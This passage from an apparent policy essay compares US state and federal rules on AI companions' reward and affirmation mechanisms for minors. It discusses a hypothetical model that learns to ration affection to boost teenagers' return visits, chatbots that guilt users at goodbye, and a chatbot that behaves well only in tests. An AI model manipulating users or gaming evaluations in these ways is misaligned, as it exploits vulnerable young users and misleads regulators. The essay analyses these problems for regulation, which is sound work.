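The bill's supporters had different worries. In letters that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April, the state's pediatricians praised the clause for tackling "variable reward" mechanisms, which they said other digital products had long used. Common Sense Media called companions addictive because they offer constant availability and undivided attention. A ban on unpredictable rewards wouldn't have affected those qualities, because they are reliable.

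The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed the clause, arguing that a blanket restriction on this kind of speech would face strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free-speech law. The government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and the group doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limiting what adults could experience. The objections from trade groups led by TechNet, as summarised by the Assembly's privacy committee in July, covered the definition of a companion chatbot, the audits, the notices and the right of users to sue, but not the ban on unpredictable rewards.

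It is still unclear why lawmakers dropped the clause. The Assembly's floor analysis of the September amendments lists several changes but not this one. The Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support over the amendments, but the loss of the reward clause was not among its four reasons. Senator Josh Becker, a co-author, told TechCrunch that the final bill avoided duties that were technically infeasible or "just a lot of paperwork for nothing", but he was talking about the bill in general. Free speech concerns are another possible reason, though lawmakers could have partly addressed them by limiting the clause to minors again.

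The draft also did not define "reward". TechCrunch's article, which AI News republished as *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* (2025), gave examples such as special messages, storylines and rare responses that users can unlock. The privacy committee's staff had in mind an unsolicited "I miss you". A company trying to obey the clause would have had to guess whether ordinary kind words counted.

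### "Or otherwise"

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) passed in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a company knows or has reason to believe a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from delivering "a system of rewards or affirmations", "either on a variable schedule or otherwise". The requirement covers only rewards or affirmations intended to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time the user spends with the companion.

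Because of the words "or otherwise," the law can cover rewards on any schedule, including a compliment after every message (continuous reinforcement) or a badge after every tenth (a fixed-ratio schedule). A company can't escape the law by making its rewards regular, and a family that sues doesn't have to work out the schedule from chat logs. Adding "affirmations" also makes it clear that words can count as rewards.

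Without a purpose test, such a rule might forbid companions from being nice to teenagers at all. The test allows a companion to comfort a teenager after a failed exam, as long as the company isn't using the comfort to keep them online. The same sentence could therefore be lawful in one app and unlawful in another, depending on the company's purpose.

The test is broad because "reinforcing behavior" isn't limited to use of the app. A companion that praises a 14-year-old for every day of piano practice is giving affirmations to reinforce behaviour. A court might well decide that lawmakers meant only behaviour that prolongs use, but the text doesn't include that limit. The exemption for software solely for education wouldn't cover a companion that merely encourages practice.

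Oregon defines a companion more narrowly. The system must be designed to simulate a relationship, and it must remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* contrasts this definition with the laws in California and Washington, which depend on what a chatbot can do. A general assistant that never asks unprompted emotional questions could fall outside Oregon's law even if a teenager treats it as a boyfriend.

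### Washington and later rules

Washington's law, which also takes effect in January 2027, lists forbidden techniques but doesn't mention reward schedules. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version the state's House passed, covers techniques that cause a chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. These include prompting the user to come back for companionship, building a romantic bond, giving excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use, and asking for purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going. The item on purchases might have applied to the user who had to pay for more messages to win back her AI boyfriend, if she had been a minor.

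The Future of Privacy Forum points out that "excessive praise" has no definition and could cover harmless conversation. A company unsure what the term covers may make its chatbot colder than lawmakers intended.

California addressed the subject again in 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Steve Padilla, who wrote the 2025 bill, co-wrote this one with two others. According to Eichen and Leong (2026), the law requires companies to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027.

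The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains no clause on variable rewards. It requires reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from flattering out of proportion to the context, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently. By default, push notifications are off, a session lasts at most an hour, and daily use stops at two hours; only a parent can change these settings. Turning off notifications keeps an "I miss you" message from reaching a child who has closed the app, which deals with the privacy committee's 2025 example more simply than a rule about intervals would have. Trade groups opposed the bill as too prescriptive, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* also records a complaint that it would cost startups disproportionately.

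Some other bills still cover only unpredictable rewards. The Office of Rep. Miller-Meeks' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), a federal bill from June, would stop companies from giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to increase engagement. The Arizona Legislature passed a bill with nearly the same wording, but the governor vetoed it, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. Both require unpredictability as well as intent, so they are narrower than Oregon's law. An amendment in the South Dakota Legislature requires intent but not unpredictability.

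Oregon's approach seems to be spreading faster. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions* lists Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska and Georgia as having similar provisions on rewards designed to maximise engagement. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes a federal bill that would let parents switch off rewards and other "maximum-engagement incentives".

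Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether or not the distortion is intended, but a habit of chatting too much might not count as significant harm. Draft rules issued by China's internet regulator in December 2025 were closer to Oregon's approach. They would have barred companies from making addiction or the replacement of social life a design goal.

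### Four cases

The table applies California's July 2025 draft and Oregon's law to a 15-year-old user.

| Case | California's draft | Oregon's law |
|---|---|---|
| A companion that is always warm | The ban on unpredictable rewards doesn't apply, but the ban on encouraging engagement might | Applies if the company uses the warmth to prolong use |
| A regenerate button | Applies if a better reply counts as a reward | Probably doesn't apply |
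| Paid card draws | Applies if the chatbot, and not just the app, provides the cards | Raises the same question, but the purpose should be easy to show |
| A model trained on return rates that learns to ration affection | Applies if affection counts as a reward | Depends on whose purpose counts, and for what |

Whether California's draft would have covered constant warmth depends on the second half of its sentence, and on what "encouraging" engagement means there. If it means urging the user to stay, a kind reply would be fine, but if it means anything that makes people write more, the draft would have covered even a good joke. Under Oregon's law, the company's records would matter most. Suppose the maker of a companion app for teenagers had trained it to earn heart reactions because these correlated with return visits, as Meta did with its assistant. Records of that choice would be strong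 evidence of purpose. A company that made its chatbot warm because testers found the cold version upsetting would have a good defence.

Read literally, California's wording could cover the regenerate button, because a better reply after a few presses could count as a variable reward. But removing the button would only leave users stuck with bad replies. Oregon's purpose test is more sensible here because it would normally exclude the button, which companies usually offer to fix mistakes. It would cover the button if a company deliberately kept first replies poor so that users would press it more.

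Paid card draws are the closest thing in these apps to a slot machine, but both texts leave a possible loophole for them because they restrict what the chatbot delivers, and a company could argue that the cards come from another part of the app. The federal bill and the Arizona bill avoid this problem by restricting what the company provides. But "points or similar rewards" describes a rare card much better than a message like "I missed you", so those bills would mostly regulate the extras rather than the conversation. The extras also have the clearest random-ratio schedules, and regulating them would probably be easier to defend in court, because nobody has to judge the content of a message to see that a card draw is random.

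### Proving a purpose nobody wrote down

In the fourth case, which is hypothetical, a company rewards its model during training for each day a teenager returns. The trained model is affectionate only some of the time with users who respond to intermittent affection. No engineer asked for this or knew it would happen.

California's draft would have covered the result without proof of intent, if affection counts as a reward. But the result would have been hard to detect, since a pattern that affects only a few users may not show up in overall figures. The draft required independent audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement on the same day as the reward clause.

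In Oregon, a family could argue that the company's purpose is clear from the training, because it chose to reward the model for bringing teenagers back and the model learned to do so by rationing affection. Similarly, a shop that pays its staff on commission wants sales even if it never tells them what to say. The company could reply that every business wants its customers to return, and that it expected the model to earn their loyalty by being better company. It could argue that this is different from delivering a system of affirmations in order to bring them back.

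A ban on maximising time also may not clearly cover efforts to raise return rates, since frequent visits can be short. But opening the app is a behaviour, so the words "reinforcing behavior" should cover it.

Training records would show what the company rewarded and how heavily. Experts could retrain the model with different weights on return rates, as Meta did with hearts, and see whether affection became scarcer as the weight rose. That would establish what caused the pattern, but not that anyone wanted it. The company's test reports and release decisions would probably be the most useful evidence of purpose. The pattern would no longer be an accident if staff saw that a version was intermittently cold and released it because retention went up, or if the company learned of the pattern from a complaint and left it alone.

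Even then, courts would have to decide how far knowing about a result implies aiming for it. Oregon's wording also gives companies a reason not to check how their models distribute affection. A company must take reasonable measures to prevent rewards that have a forbidden purpose, but it can more easily say it had no such purpose if it never checked.

Families can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but only if they have suffered a loss or injury. They also usually wouldn't see the company's records until after they sued.

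A test of foreseeability would suit this case better. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have barred companies from offering children a companion that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Rationed affection wasn't among the harms named in the bill's summary. If a future law added it, a family would need to show only that the company should have foreseen the risk. But nobody has yet shown that engagement training makes a companion ration affection, so a company could reasonably say it hadn't foreseen the risk.

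### Limits on what companies may optimise

A more direct rule would forbid companies from training companion AI for minors on session length or return rates. An inspector could check this in the training code without deciding which replies are affectionate or what anyone intended. The rule would also address the cause of the fourth case.

The main problem is that companies could still optimize for engagement indirectly. They could train on users' heart reactions or annotators' preferences instead, or release only the versions that raise retention. A ban that covered all of these would take away some useful information about quality, because people also leave when a chatbot is bad. Since one model often serves both adults and children, a rule for minors might require companies to build a separate model or change the one everyone uses.

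Adam's Law may already contain a weak version of this limit. It allows companies to use children's personal information from chats only where necessary for a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining a service the child has requested. Training a model to bring children back more often doesn't seem necessary for that, though a company might argue that improving the model is part of maintaining the service.

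### Disclosure of metrics

Lawmakers could instead require companies to publish the measures they use to train their models and to choose between versions. This would cost little and leave companies free to design their products. It would also make a company's purpose easier to prove, since a company that had declared thirty-day retention as its main goal could hardly deny it later.

But disclosure alone wouldn't make any companion less manipulative, and few teenagers would read it. Companies could also describe their goals vaguely, since "user satisfaction" might mean a survey or a count of hearts. Existing reporting duties don't provide this disclosure. California's 2025 law requires annual reports on crisis referrals and suicide protocols, but not on engagement. The audits under Adam's Law go further, but they only check compliance with that law, and the public sees only a high-level summary.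 Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which probably leaves out many makers of companion apps.

### Tests at the goodbye

Regulators could also test how chatbots respond when users try to leave, which requires neither access to the company's records nor proof of its purpose. De Freitas and colleagues showed that this is practical by simulating goodbyes, and the one app that used no manipulative tactics shows that companies can meet a strict standard. If an app gets through 200 goodbyes without a manipulative reply, its true rate of such replies in similar conversations is probably below 1.5%.

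Such a test could be used to enforce rules in both Oregon and Washington. Oregon's rule bars companion AI from simulating distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy, when a minor tries to end a conversation, use the AI less or delete an account. "Please don't leave, I need you!" clearly breaks this rule. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" probably doesn't, because it arouses curiosity instead. Yet this kind of hint kept people writing longer than any other tactic. Washington's rule against discouraging breaks might cover it.

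A company could also train its chatbot to behave well when users say goodbye and change nothing else. Tests with simulated users who all behave alike would miss a chatbot that manipulates only the few people who respond to manipulation. Testers could vary the users' personalities and give them weeks of shared history with the chatbot, but each extra type of user would need its own set of conversations.
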